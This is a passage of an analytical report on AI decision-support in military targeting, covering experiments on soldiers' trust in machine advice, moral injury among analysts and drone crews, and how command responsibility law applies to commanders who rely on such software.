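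One possible reason soldiers prefer a human source is that AI has limitations and leaves gaps in accountability. Shereshevky, Gross and Shandler considered in advance whether this might influence decision-makers, in *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*. An officer who approves a bad strike on a colleague's word can at least blame the colleague. But fear of blame could also lead officers to follow the software, as Hay's point about those who defy it suggests. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whom the army punished for the most recent mistake.

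### Shooting with labels on the screen

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested a decision much closer to the fighting. Each of 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy played a gunner who had to protect a reconnaissance team, using a remote weapon controlled from a shelter 500 metres away. They watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds, each showing an unknown person with a rifle, a handgun, a camera or a phone. They could shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent.

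Some clips had no labels. Others had labels like those produced by image-recognition software, some of which were wrong. The labels made no statistically significant difference to whether the cadets made the right decision.

The cadets had plenty of room for improvement, but a correct label didn't noticeably help them. In the clips where the person carried either a rifle or a camera, they did far worse when it was a camera. If the published estimates come from an ordinary logit model, which is standard for this kind of study, cadets made the right decision about 93 percent of the time when the person held a rifle and only about 29 percent of the time when it was a camera, meaning that they usually shot the person with the camera.

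Eighty-one participants are too few to show that labels have no effect. In the clearer version of those clips, correct labels made an estimated difference of zero, with a margin of about 0.4 either way, on a scale where changing the rifle to a camera made a difference of 1.7. The margin was wider for the other clips, up to almost 0.8, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Dobos and colleagues had also warned participants that the labels could be wrong. The researchers suggest that this warning may have made some cadets ignore the labels altogether, and that people tend to prefer what they see for themselves. Both explanations limit how far the result applies to a headquarters. The gunners could look at the person on the screen, but an analyst given a man's high score for probable membership of an armed group has no comparable way to check it, because the score summarises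 thousands of phone records that no one could read in the time available.

### What officers say they would trust

In an article for the Modern War Institute, Lushenko describes a survey of American war-college officers that he ran in October 2023. He presented the officers with imaginary wars in which US forces used a new AI-enhanced technology. He varied nine of the technology's features at random and asked the officers to rate their trust in working with it on a five-point scale. Since each officer rated nine versions, he could estimate how much each feature affected their trust.

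The officers trusted the technology more if it did non-lethal work such as collecting intelligence, if humans supervised it, and if it rarely misidentified targets. One officer wanted precision above 95 percent for any strike system that had no human to hold accountable. Trust also rose when the technology protected civilians and friendly troops, contributed more to the mission, and complied with international law. Legal compliance raised trust even when the officers read that rivals such as China or Russia were adopting similar technology.

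Some of these answers are more about whether respondents approve of a tool than whether they trust it to work. One officer distrusted any system that could kill one or two thousand civilians to save no more than two soldiers. The officer evidently expected such a system to work as intended but objected to what it would do.

This is more useful for deciding which systems officers would accept than for predicting what they would do with one when tired and under pressure. The officers had time to think, and none of them had to answer to a superior for a missed target. Lushenko's cadets, who tolerated inaccurate systems more than the officers did, might also behave differently with a real system. The West Point cadets in the aircraft experiment were fairly good at resisting bad advice.

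### Why reports from the field look different

The experiments suggest that soldiers are often wary of machine advice. Accounts from Gaza describe something close to automatic approval, including reported 20-second reviews of Lavender's targets. Both the experiments and the accounts may be accurate, because the experiments left out most of the factors that might lead an analyst to approve the machine's recommendations.

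The most important factor missing from these experiments is orders. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an army's procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior leaders and not with a bias in the individual operator. Some Israeli officers described something like this to journalists, saying that the army had approved automatic use of Lavender's lists. An analyst under such a policy could have serious doubts about the software and still routinely approve its targets. Experiments in which participants decide freely can't detect this kind of reliance without trust.

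The aircraft experiments also lacked some of the pressure of real operations. They allowed only seconds for a first look, but nobody had a quota or was at the end of a night shift with a superior asking for more targets. During the 2026 war with Iran, Noah Sylvia of the London think tank RUSI said that the faster tempo put commanders under "greater pressure to create targets more quickly", according to The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026). This is an outside analyst's view, but it fits the Israeli officers' accounts of days with too few targets.

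The advisers in the experiments also made far more mistakes than a working system would. The adviser in the aircraft task was wrong half the time, and some participants could see this in the easier rounds. Lavender's reported error rate was about 10 percent. An analyst who has just approved a long run of apparently sound targets is likely to examine the next one less carefully than a cadet who has just caught the computer making an obvious error. If Lyell and Coiera are right, experiments with unreliable advisers will understate automation bias.

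Participants may also be more careful because they know that researchers will study their answers, as another reader of Schneier's post suspected. But they know that nobody will die if they approve the wrong strike, which could make them careless. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

The testimony in the field reports is good evidence that very quick approvals happened, but it doesn't reliably show how common they were. Six officers chose to talk to +972 Magazine, and officers whose reviews were slow and uneventful had less reason to contact a journalist. Dwoskin's sources described some checks that took hours. A quick review also doesn't prove that the reviewer deferred to the machine. The evidence lacks a figure for how many recommendations analysts rejected, and in particular how many of the wrong ones.

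Policy can overcome wariness fairly easily. RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* predicted that commanders would want several human sources to cross-check the targets suggested by Gospel, since the system reportedly gave no detailed reasons for its choices. This fits the replica experiment well. But according to Dwoskin's sources, the Israeli army relaxed its requirement for human-derived intelligence at the start of the war.

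Staff who distrust an AI system can still approve far more strikes than trusting staff did before the system was introduced. Shereshevsky contrasts a traditional process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day. Even if analysts were extremely averse to the system and rejected nine out of ten of its suggestions, they would approve five a day, or about 1,800 a year. Evidence that soldiers distrust the software therefore does not guarantee that they will use less force.

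### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could test these explanations during a military exercise, where nobody would be at risk. Suppose 60 analysts each review 100 target folders over a long shift. Ten of the folders contain a planted mistake that a careful reader would find, such as a recent photograph of children in the yard of a supposed barracks. Researchers tell half the analysts that an AI system prepared the folders and the other half that a colleague did. In each group, some analysts work at their own pace, while others have a quota and a superior who keeps asking for numbers.

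The researchers would count how many planted mistakes each group approved and how many sound targets it rejected. If analysts approve more mistakes under the AI label even without a quota, the lawyers and ethicists are right about automation bias. If analysts approve more mistakes with a quota, and equally so under both labels, the problem is pressure, and training people to be sceptical of AI won't fix it. If the AI label increases mistakes only when there is a quota, the existing experiments missed the bias because their participants weren't under pressure.

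Sixty analysts would give 600 chances to catch a mistake, or 150 in each of the four groups. That should be enough to detect a large difference but not a small one. The folders would have to closely resemble real ones, and the mistakes should be rare, since analysts who find one in the first ten minutes will start looking for more.

Armies may already have some of the evidence, because software that passes targets from analyst to officer to commander presumably records who approved what, and when. A rejection rate close to zero would support the accounts of automatic approval, particularly if later reviews found many mistakes among the approved targets, while a high rate would support the experiments. The logs couldn't show what people were thinking, but they would cover everyone involved, including officers who never spoke to a reporter.

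### Individuals and teams

All of these studies measured the choices or opinions of individuals. The aircraft experiments presented the adviser as a teammate, but participants had no actual colleagues to consult. Kahn and colleagues suggest team experiments as a next step. The NASA cockpit studies, in which crews tended to follow an electronic checklist's wrong suggestions, come closest to this, and their results are more worrying than those with single cadets. However, pilots and targeting staff do very different work, and the cockpit software was much simpler.

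A second analyst is a useful check only if they examine the target themselves. Suppose, hypothetically, that each of two analysts would catch a wrong target 70 percent of the time. If they work independently, both miss it 9 percent of the time. If the second assumes that the first has looked properly, the error gets through 30 percent of the time, as it would with one analyst. This is a problem for any staff whose members look at the same screen, see the same confidence score and think well of one another. Close colleagues may be especially tempted to skip the second check.

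Colleagues also shape what people think of a machine, as the drivers at Fort Carson apparently did for the gunners. In a targeting cell, one respected analyst who calls the software rubbish or brilliant could change how everyone there uses it within a week. An experiment on individuals would record this as a difference in personal attitudes, even though the group produced it.

The exercise with planted mistakes could be extended to test the effect of cohesion. Researchers would give the same folders to people working alone, to groups of strangers and to teams that had served together for months. If the established teams caught more mistakes than the strangers, that would be direct evidence that cohesion protects against bad advice. If they caught fewer, it would suggest that people who trust each other check each other less.

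## Moral injury among those who act on machine advice

When a mistaken target gets past every check, some of the people who approved it or fired at it will find out. Many will feel terrible for a while and recover. Others may suffer moral injury, which is lasting distress from doing, failing to prevent or witnessing something that violates one's moral beliefs, or from betrayal by those in authority. Most of the research concerns veterans, drone crews and medical staff, so predictions about people who act on advice from software are largely inference.

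### Two definitions

Jonathan Shay, a psychiatrist who treated Vietnam veterans in Boston for 20 years, apparently coined the term "moral injury". In *Moral Injury*, Shay (2014) sets three conditions that must all hold: someone betrays what is right, that person has legitimate authority, and a great deal is at stake. His model is Achilles, whose commander in the *Iliad* dishonours him in front of the army by seizing his prize.

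*Moral injury and moral repair in war veterans* (Litz, Stein and colleagues, 2009) drew attention to soldiers' own actions. It defines moral injury as the lasting harm that can follow when people commit, fail to prevent or witness acts that violate their deeply held moral beliefs.

Shay describes a case that fits only the second definition. A Marine sniper in Fallujah, Iraq, was supporting a unit that had lost several men to a hidden enemy marksman. When he found the marksman in his scope, he saw a baby strapped to the man's chest. The Marine believed that the law of war and his rules of engagement allowed the shot even if the baby died, and that he owed it to the men he was protecting. He fired and saw the round land. No superior had betrayed him, so Shay's own definition doesn't apply, but he may feel for the rest of his life that he did something unforgivable.

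Shay heard the story at a conference and only supposes that the Marine still carries the memory, so it is an illustration rather than a diagnosis. But it closely fits targeting work, where a commander may correctly judge a strike proportionate and the analyst who prepared it may still be unable to live with having helped to kill a child.

The choice of definition also affects the remedy. *Moral injury research at a crossroads* describes the 2009 paper as a shift from relationships to damage inside the individual. An analyst troubled by her own actions may need a therapist or a chaplain. But if the trouble is what her commander did, treating her leaves the cause in place for the next analyst under that commander.

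### How it differs from trauma and guilt

Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) is mainly a response to danger. Shay describes it as habits that made sense while other people were trying to kill you and that persist after the danger has passed. A gunner who has been through a bombardment may still throw himself to the floor when a door slams. An analyst who worked far from the front may have no such reflex but may no longer believe she is a decent person.

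Many people have both moral injury and PTSD, but one can occur without the other. Grimell (2023), in *Moral injury*, interviewed 24 Swedish veterans whose mental health had deteriorated although they did not meet the criteria for PTSD, and found a deep and lasting moral conflict. Because he chose veterans whose deterioration PTSD could not explain, the interviews can't show how common moral injury without PTSD is.

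Guilt, shame, loss of trust and loss of meaning are possible symptoms of moral injury. In *Moral trauma, moral distress, moral injury, and moral injury disorder*, VanderWeele, Wortham and colleagues (2025) distinguish moral injury from moral distress by its persistence. If an analyst feels sick for a week after a bad strike, reports the mistake and helps correct the procedure, she has suffered moral distress. They would call it moral injury if she still doubted her own goodness and trusted no officer two years later.

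Researchers measure moral injury with questionnaires, and VanderWeele and colleagues cite a review that found 22 different ones in use with military groups. Some measure exposure to potentially injurious events, some measure symptoms, and some measure both. The two measures give very different numbers. In a survey of Swedish veterans, *The prevalence and long-term effects of PTSD and moral injury*, 504 people, or 26 percent of the sample, had faced a morally challenging situation on deployment. Only eight of them scored above the cut-off for moral injury, which is 1.6 percent of the 504 and about 0.4 percent of the whole sample. A study of a targeting cell that counted only events could therefore make the problem look many times larger than one that counted symptoms.

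The Swedish rate may be a poor guide to the rate among people who kill. Most of the events quoted in the survey involve being unable to help, such as when a camp hospital would not admit a wounded civilian. By contrast, *Development of a Group Psychotherapy for Combat Veterans With Moral Injury* gives estimates that 10 to 30 percent of American combat infantry in Iraq and Afghanistan reported killing noncombatants.

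Moral injury is still not a psychiatric diagnosis. In December 2024 the American Psychiatric Association approved a change to its diagnostic manual, the DSM-5-TR, that widened an existing code, Z65.8, to "Moral, Religious, or Spiritual Problem". The code covers experiences that disrupt a person's understanding of right and wrong, or their sense of the goodness of themselves, others or institutions. A clinician can now use it to record that a drone operator's problem is moral, but conditions with such codes "are not mental disorders", according to the manual.

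Some specialists do not want moral injury to become a diagnosis. Several of the experts interviewed for *Cross-disciplinary insights on moral injury conceptualization and care* feared that a diagnosis would make patients responsible for their own recovery and hide what the organisation had done. Some also argued that moral pain can be a sign of a working conscience. If they are right, a targeting cell whose members feel nothing after killing a family by mistake isn't necessarily healthy, even if they score low on a moral injury questionnaire.

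### Drone crews and intelligence analysts

Drone crews are the closest well-studied group to users of targeting software, because they also help to kill from a distance using a screen. *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators* (Nelson, Wilson and Kurina, 2022) examined the records of 678,548 enlisted soldiers from 2012 to 2014, including 2,856 drone operators. Doctors had diagnosed PTSD in 3.26 percent of the drone operators and 6.87 percent of the others. After adjustment for age, combat experience and other differences, the operators' risk of a diagnosis was 34 percent lower.

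The finding is reassuring about PTSD, but less so about distress in general. The operators were also 35 percent less likely to take a PTSD screening test, and among soldiers who took it, the operators' adjusted scores did not differ significantly from the others'. Nelson and colleagues accounted for testing in their analysis of diagnoses, but an operator who hides his symptoms to protect his job gets neither a test nor a diagnosis.

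Intelligence operators show a similar gap between PTSD and other distress. In an anonymous online survey, 2.5 percent of intelligence operators and 2 percent of other personnel in the same units had PTSD symptoms, but more of the intelligence operators were in psychological distress. One would expect moral injury to cause distress without PTSD, but night shifts and overwork could cause it too.

*Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review from a Chinese military hospital, reports more guilt and shame among drone crews who carry out strikes than among those who only watch. However, the review is unreliable. It gives the PTSD rate in Nelson and colleagues' study as 8.2 percent and cites the same study as evidence for the difference between the roles, but that study mainly compared drone operators with all other soldiers.

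Better evidence may come from a study that Congress ordered in the US defence act for 2026, which requires the Pentagon to examine PTSD, burnout, moral injury and other conditions in people who use or support drones in combat. According to DefenseScoop's *Annual defense policy bill calls for psychological study on drone operators, analysts* (2025), the study will include those who analyse combat imagery or make targeting assessments, and will compare drone personnel with aircrews and with troops in non-flying combat roles. The Pentagon must deliver the results within a year of the act's signing. The article does not mention AI tools. A question about whether software had recommended the target would be easy to add and would allow a direct comparison within the same units.

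Research from current wars is of limited help. *Clinician Assessed Rates of PTSD and Complex PTSD in a Medical‐Rehabilitation Sample* reports that 67.4 percent of the Ukrainian soldiers interviewed had PTSD or its more severe form, complex PTSD. They were all in medical rehabilitation, so the rate for the whole army is presumably lower. *At the edge of war*, which discusses military chaplains, notes that most research on moral injury is done after people have left the military, and relatively little during a war.

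Two recent studies from the region where Lavender was used concern health workers. Toker, Shirazki and colleagues (2026) set out to test whether organisational support protected staff at a hospital in northern Israel, in *Between Patient Care and Personal Safety During Missile Attacks*. *Moral Injury in Gaza* surveyed 140 health workers and found that 76 percent had witnessed colleagues' moral violations, 47 percent felt personally betrayed, and 28 percent said they had acted against their own morals. The respondents volunteered through professional forums and social media, and their job was to save lives. Still, the survey suggests that people can be hurt more often by what others do than by their own acts.

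### Comrades and leaders as protection

Shay believes that armies can prevent much moral injury through cohesion, training and leaders who are expert, ethical and properly supported. He bases this on decades of working with patients and advising the military, which is valuable experience but not a comparison of units. Xue and colleagues similarly suggest that remote crews suffer partly because they lack the camaraderie of deployed troops.

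Secrecy makes comrades especially important in this work. An analyst often can't tell her husband what she did that day, so she can talk only to those who were in the room, and a smaller targeting cell leaves fewer of them. Front-line troops may offer little comfort. When the Pentagon announced a medal for drone operators in 2013, troops called it the "Nintendo Medal", according to Army Times' *DOD ordered to study mental health impacts among military drone pilots* (2026), and the Pentagon soon cancelled it.

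Close bonds can also make things worse. *Risk Factors for Moral Injury Among Canadian Armed Forces Personnel* uses a 2018 survey of 2,941 people, in which the stressful deployment experiences that most strongly predicted moral injury were feeling responsible for an ally's death and being unable to respond in a threatening situation. Losing a friend presumably hurts more than losing a stranger, although the survey summary doesn't compare the two. Moral injury may also cause the feeling of responsibility, because people with a moral injury are likely to blame themselves for deaths they could not have prevented.

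Nelson and colleagues suggest that Army drone operators, who often support their own units, may watch people they know being killed or wounded. An Air Force crew on another continent is less likely to see this, and the same is presumably true of a targeting cell at a corps headquarters.

Military sexual trauma also predicted moral injury in the Canadian survey, whether or not respondents had deployed. A unit can look close-knit to outsiders even when the main danger to some of its members comes from others in the unit.

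Shared wrongdoing is harder to study. Grimell explains his interviews by proposing that part of a person's sense of self holds a group's morality. A soldier who has absorbed his unit's standards may feel fine about a strike as long as everyone around him does. His colleagues' reassurance then protects him while he stays in the unit, but may stop helping once he no longer accepts their standards.

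### Does the machine absorb the guilt?

There are at least five predictions about how decision-support software will change moral injury. In principle, they could all be true, since one person may feel little at first and a great deal later.

| Prediction | For a targeting cell | For a crew that only executes |
|---|---|---|
| The machine absorbs guilt | Analysts feel less responsible at the time, especially if they saw only a score | Little change, because the crew already acted on other people's judgement |
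| Injury comes later | Analysts suffer when they learn that the advice was wrong | The crew suffers only if somebody tells them |
| Commanders betray juniors | Analysts blame whoever set the threshold or quota | The crew may blame the cell as well |
| Moral skill fades | Analysts get worse at noticing doubtful cases | Little change, unless the crew can see the target |
| Fewer mistakes | Fewer injuries, unless a few people handle many more strikes | Fewer injuries, unless the number of strikes rises faster than accuracy |

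The first prediction comes from Cummings (2006). *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* describes how an interface can act as a moral buffer, distancing people from the consequences of their decisions. Its recommendations may seem to come from an authority, and users may even start to treat the computer as the one who decided. Cummings gives the example of APACHE, a hospital system that estimates when further treatment would be futile. A doctor could tell herself that the computer, not she, had turned off the life support.

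Cummings suggests this is possible but has no data of her own. Some of her supporting evidence comes from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which 70 percent of participants refused to keep giving electric shocks when they could see the victim, compared with only 35 percent when they could not. She also cites interviews with 29 computer science students, who held computers at least partly responsible for computer errors. Neither study involved software that recommends a decision to someone who then acts on it.

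A more direct test comes from *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), in which 274 people recruited online oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions. An AI system let some participants choose from all six and limited others to four, two or one. The last emergency ended in a crash whatever they chose. Participants then rated how responsible they were.

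People with only one option felt less responsible than those with more. Having two, four or six options made no significant difference. The AI therefore reduced people's sense of responsibility only when it left them no real choice, and when that happened, feeling less responsible was reasonable.

It is also unclear whether the guilt shifted to the machine, as Cummings's theory predicts. Faas and colleagues write in their abstract that blame for the AI did not differ between the groups, but in their results they report a significant difference between people with one option and people with six.

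An analyst who gets one recommended target at a time has a real choice, unlike the participants with one option. Those participants could only accept the action or reject everything, and rejecting everything could not save the drone. When the analyst rejects a target, she leaves a building standing. On this evidence she should feel responsible, unless a quota or an impatient superior makes refusal impossible in practice. A gun crew with a fire order is closer to the one-option group, whether or not AI produced the order.

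The experiment with a replica targeting system is another reason for doubt, because Israeli military personnel were less willing to approve strikes recommended by a machine than strikes recommended by a human officer. If the machine relieved them of guilt in advance, one would expect them to approve more readily. But the experiment did not measure how participants felt afterwards, and the victims were imaginary. Dobos and colleagues point out that real operators might defer to a system to spare themselves the blame.

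Cummings also suggests that designers involve as few people as possible in a decision, because people in large groups tend to feel less responsible. This would favour small targeting cells, but the analysts in them would then bear more of the responsibility if something went wrong.

### Learning later that the advice was wrong

A buffer against moral injury that works on the day of a strike may not last. VanderWeele and colleagues allow for moral injury that begins when a person reinterprets a past event, and *The role of measurement in moral injury care* includes learning about wrongs committed by others in one's group or institution as a possible cause. *The Psychiatric Ramifications of Moral Injury Among Veterans* reports that moral conflict often surfaces when people leave the military. These sources offer only definitions and clinical observations, but they make delayed injury plausible.

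What people learn depends on their job. Analysts who examine the damage may see the bodies within hours. The helicopter crews at Barisha might have learned only from a news interview that the men in the vehicle were labourers, and only from a book that software had detected the vehicle. Such a crew cannot later check what the staff knew.

The discovery need not cause guilt, since an analyst may conclude that the database was wrong and that nobody in her position could have known. Much probably depends on whether she could have found the mistake. She has good reason to blame herself if she relied on the score despite having an hour and a recent photograph of the children, but better reason to blame her superiors if she had 20 seconds and an order to keep up.

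An army could keep delayed injury low by never investigating its strikes or by not telling its staff the results. Doing so would spare some analysts a great deal of pain but would also let them repeat their mistakes. Researchers could learn more by following two groups for several years after the same kind of error, one in units that routinely share the results of investigations and one in units that don't.

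### Commanders who set the thresholds

Software makes it easy for one person to decide how much error is acceptable and another to live with the memory of the result. For example, a commander lowers the software's threshold for flagging people in a single meeting. An analyst then spends the night approving the extra names and may see footage of what happened to them.

Shay's definition of moral injury fits this situation well. The commander has legitimate authority and the stakes are very high, so the remaining condition is that the order betrays what is right. Israeli officers who told journalists about lower thresholds and fixed allowances for civilian deaths were evidently troubled by some of what they had seen, but newspaper interviews are not enough to diagnose them with moral injury.

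The Swedish survey includes a case with the same structure that didn't involve software. Soldiers prepared to rescue a police post under attack, but their commanders kept them in camp out of doubt and fear, and the people at the post "were left to their fate". Although the soldiers had done nothing wrong themselves, they still considered it a moral challenge years later.

Betrayal is probably the best supported of the five predictions, because it requires only that subordinates have to carry out a leader's decision they consider wrong, not that they feel anything unusual about machines. It also has the clearest consequences for cohesion. Shay writes that when moral injury destroys trust, people come to expect harm, exploitation and humiliation from others. An analyst in that state is unlikely to raise doubts with her commander.

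The people who vouch for a program can betray those who rely on it, though the program itself can't. If a commander knows that one in ten of a system's targets is wrong but tells his staff that it is reliable, they may feel deceived when they find out. He could reduce that risk by telling them the error rate and why he accepts it. Shay contrasts leaders who share danger with those in Vietnam who shouted instructions from a helicopter at 6,000 feet. A commander at headquarters can't share the danger of the front, but it could also help if he watched footage of some of the results with his staff.

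### Moral skill

The philosopher Shannon Vallor has warned of moral deskilling, in which people lose the ability to make ethical judgements because machines leave them too little practice. As Dobos and colleagues explain it, such judgement requires noticing what matters in a situation, weighing it and acting on the result. An analyst who has spent two years confirming the boxes a machine highlights may no longer notice that a supposed barracks has a playground.

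The argument about moral deskilling is reasonable but mostly untested. Cummings cites research in which too much automation eroded operators' skills, but in technical work such as monitoring equipment. Software can also erode skills only if people rely on it, and the Australian cadets seemed to ignore theirs. Vallor's title, *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, allows for the opposite effect. If software takes over the search for data, analysts could spend the time they save on the hard cases, provided that nobody gives them more targets to work on instead.

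Deskilling would spare people distress at the time if it kept them from noticing a moral problem. But Dobos and colleagues note that veterans still need moral judgement in civilian life, and old conflicts often surface when people leave the military. Veterans with little practice in thinking about right and wrong would then have to make sense of the worst things they had done.

An army could test for deskilling by having analysts review a few target folders without software every six months, some containing an ethical problem that no rule covers. If those who use the software most get steadily worse at spotting these problems, Vallor's concern is justified.

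### Fewer mistakes, but fewer people to bear them

More accurate software would reduce moral injury from mistaken killings if everything else stayed the same, because there would be fewer such killings. But armies that adopt the software also tend to change the size of the staff and the number of strikes.

Suppose a staff of 200 approves 100 strikes a year, ten of which kill the wrong people. Ten gun crews carry out the strikes, so each crew fires one mistaken strike a year on average. The army then replaces the staff with a cell of 20 that uses software, and the error rate falls from 10 percent to 4 percent. If the number of strikes stays at 100, there are four mistakes a year, and each crew fires a mistaken strike once every two and a half years on average. But the number of mistakes per member of staff rises from 0.05 to 0.2 a year, because the staff is a tenth of its former size.

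If the cell uses its speed to approve 1,000 strikes a year, 40 of them are mistakes, or two for each member of the cell and four for each crew. Everyone who remains and the civilians are worse off than before.

These numbers are invented. Moral injury also may not rise in proportion to mistakes, because someone who approves dozens of targets a day may not remember any of them. But in the first version, fewer civilians die and the gun crews have less to regret, while each analyst has four times as many mistakes to live with.

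## Command responsibility and its application to AI advice

An analyst can feel guilty for years about a strike that broke no law, but criminal liability is a separate matter. For the analyst's commander, it often depends on command responsibility, the doctrine under which a commander can go to prison for failing to prevent or punish crimes by forces under his control, even if he never ordered them.

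A prosecutor has to prove four things, which the ICRC's *Command responsibility and failure to act*, a legal summary from the International Committee of the Red Cross, sets out in similar terms:

- A crime by subordinates: people under the commander have committed a war crime or are about to.
- Effective control: the commander has the material ability to prevent or punish the crime. Rank on paper is neither necessary nor sufficient.
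- A mental element: the commander knew about the crime, or falls under a standard somewhat short of knowledge, which differs between courts.
- Failure to act: the commander did not take the necessary and reasonable measures within his power.

A captain who hears that one of his platoons is shooting prisoners could arrest the lieutenant or at least report the killings. If he does neither and the shooting continues, he is liable, even though he never touched a prisoner. The charge would fail if the killers belonged to an allied unit that he had no power over.

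Command responsibility applies well below the rank of general. A definition in the ICRC's casebook includes commanders at every level, from high-level strategic leaders down to non-commissioned members with a few subordinates, so the officer who runs a 20-person targeting cell could also be a commander.

### From Yamashita to Bemba

General Tomoyuki Yamashita commanded Japanese forces in the Philippines when troops there murdered and raped civilians on an enormous scale, especially in Manila in early 1945. He said he had not known about the crimes and that American attacks had cut his communications. A US military commission still sentenced him to death, reasoning that a commander may be criminally liable when such crimes are widespread and he makes no effective attempt to discover and control them. The US Supreme Court let the conviction stand. Justice Frank Murphy dissented, objecting that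 American forces had wrecked Yamashita's ability to command and that an American court was now punishing him for commanding badly. The commission never clearly found that Yamashita knew of the crimes, so its decision, read broadly, came close to punishing him for the post he held.

Two American tribunals at Nuremberg were more careful in 1948. In the High Command case, against Field Marshal Wilhelm von Leeb and other senior German officers, the judges refused to infer guilt from an officer's place in the chain of command. They required a personal failure amounting to "a wanton, immoral disregard" of what subordinates were doing. In the Hostages case, against generals whose troops had shot thousands of civilians in the Balkans as reprisals, the judges held that a commander could not plead ignorance of reports that had reached his headquarters. If the reports were obviously inadequate, he had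 to ask for better ones. The Hostages rule fits a modern headquarters rather well, because commanders often receive a target as one line on a list.

Additional Protocol I, which supplements the Geneva Conventions, put the doctrine into treaty form in 1977. *Article 86* (ICRC treaty database, 1977) holds superiors responsible for failing to take all feasible measures to stop a breach if they knew of it or "had information which should have enabled them to conclude" that it was happening. Article 87 obliges commanders to prevent, suppress and report breaches. Neither Israel nor the United States has ratified the protocol, but the ICRC regards a very similar rule as customary law, which binds all states.

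The Yugoslavia tribunal, which the United Nations set up in 1993, worked out most of the details of command responsibility. The Čelebići case concerned a prison camp in Bosnia where guards killed, tortured and raped detainees. The judges convicted Zdravko Mucić, who ran the camp in practice, and acquitted Zejnil Delalić, an influential local figure who had no such power over the guards. On appeal in 2001, the tribunal held that a commander is not liable merely for failing to find out about crimes. Some warning must have been available to him, but it can be general. Knowing that some of his soldiers were violent, or had been drinking before a mission, could be enough.

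Sefer Halilović, a senior officer in the Bosnian army, was acquitted because the prosecution could not prove that he had effective control over the soldiers who massacred civilians in two villages in 1993. He was prominent and had led a team of inspectors in the area, but that did not make the killers his subordinates. The trial judges also described command responsibility as liability for the commander's own failure to act. A commander is not held responsible as though he had committed the murders himself, although their gravity affects his sentence.

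Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician with his own militia, was the first commander the International Criminal Court (ICC) convicted for crimes committed by his troops, who had murdered, raped and looted in the Central African Republic in 2002 and 2003. In 2018 the appeals judges acquitted him by three votes to two, partly because the majority thought the trial judges had underestimated how hard it was for him to investigate and discipline troops in a foreign country. The majority held that a commander need not take every conceivable measure and may choose the one that least disrupts his operations, as long as he can reasonably expect it to work.

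The Bemba appeal did not settle whether a prosecutor must show that better supervision would have made a difference. The court's statute makes a commander liable for crimes committed "as a result of" his failure to exercise proper control. The judges disagreed about whether this wording requires proof of causation, and a comment on the ICC Forum argues that it does not. If such proof is required, prosecutors of a commander who ignored warnings about a targeting program would have to show what a proper response would have changed.

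### "Should have known" and "consciously disregarded"

Article 28 of the *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court* (1998) sets different mental standards for military commanders and civilian superiors. A military commander is liable if he "either knew or, owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known" about subordinates' crimes. A civilian superior is liable if he "knew, or consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them. The table compares these standards with the older ones. Its last column assumes that subordinates committed crimes while using a targeting program.

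| Rule | Who it covers | What suffices without actual knowledge | A superior who never asked how well the program worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I, Article 86 | Superiors | "had information which should have enabled them to conclude" | Probably not liable unless some warning of the crimes was available |
| Customary law, ICRC's Rule 153 | Commanders and other superiors | "had reason to know" | Much the same |
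| Rome Statute, Article 28(a) | Military commanders | "should have known" | Possibly liable, if a competent commander would have asked and discovered the crimes |
| Rome Statute, Article 28(b) | Other superiors, such as ministers | "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" | Not liable without clear information to disregard |

The differences are deliberate. According to a document published by the ICC, the diplomats who negotiated Additional Protocol I abandoned the phrase "should have known", whereas even the earliest drafts of Article 28 used it. An analysis from the Global Policy Forum describes conflicting Yugoslavia tribunal judgments on the mental standard, and supports "should have known" because it makes commanders more accountable.

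Commentators sometimes confuse the standards. *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) cites Rule 153 for "should have known", but the rule's wording is "had reason to know". The paper also proposes treating software developers and procurement officers as commanders. Many of these people are civilians, and an ICC prosecutor would have to meet the harder "consciously disregarded" test against most of them. A company engineer's careless failure to notice how soldiers were using a program would not meet that test.

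Several recent ICC arrest warrants rely on Article 28, though the court's public summaries of them do not mention AI. The 2023 warrant for Vladimir Putin concerns the deportation of Ukrainian children. Four warrants from 2024 concern missile strikes on Ukraine's power grid. They name Sergei Shoigu, Russia's former defence minister, and three senior officers, Valery Gerasimov, Sergei Kobylash and Viktor Sokolov. In November 2024 the court issued warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. It accused them of using starvation as a weapon and, as civilian superiors, of failing to prevent or punish attacks on civilians in Gaza. The judges said the evidence allowed findings on only two such attacks. In July 2025 they refused Israel's request to withdraw the warrants. At the end of 2025 all seven warrants remained in force and none of the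 suspects had appeared in court.

National courts may matter more in practice, since the ICC acts only when states don't. The Case Matrix Network's *ICL Guidelines Command Responsibility* counted at least 16 member states with all or many of Article 28(a)'s requirements in their own law, and at least 50 other states with some provision for punishing commanders.

### Other ways to hold someone responsible

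A commander who orders a crime is directly responsible for it, so a prosecutor does not need to rely on command responsibility. This is easy to overlook when software is involved. Scharf and Bazzy describe an Israeli strike in late 2023 on Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander whom an experimental audio tool had located from his phone calls. Officers approved the strike despite warnings that several apartment buildings would have to be destroyed, and more than 125 civilians died. Scharf and Bazzy think the case shows how AI complicates accountability, but the tool apparently located Biari correctly, since the strike killed him. The legal dispute is about whether killing him justified so many civilian deaths, and identifiable people made that judgement.

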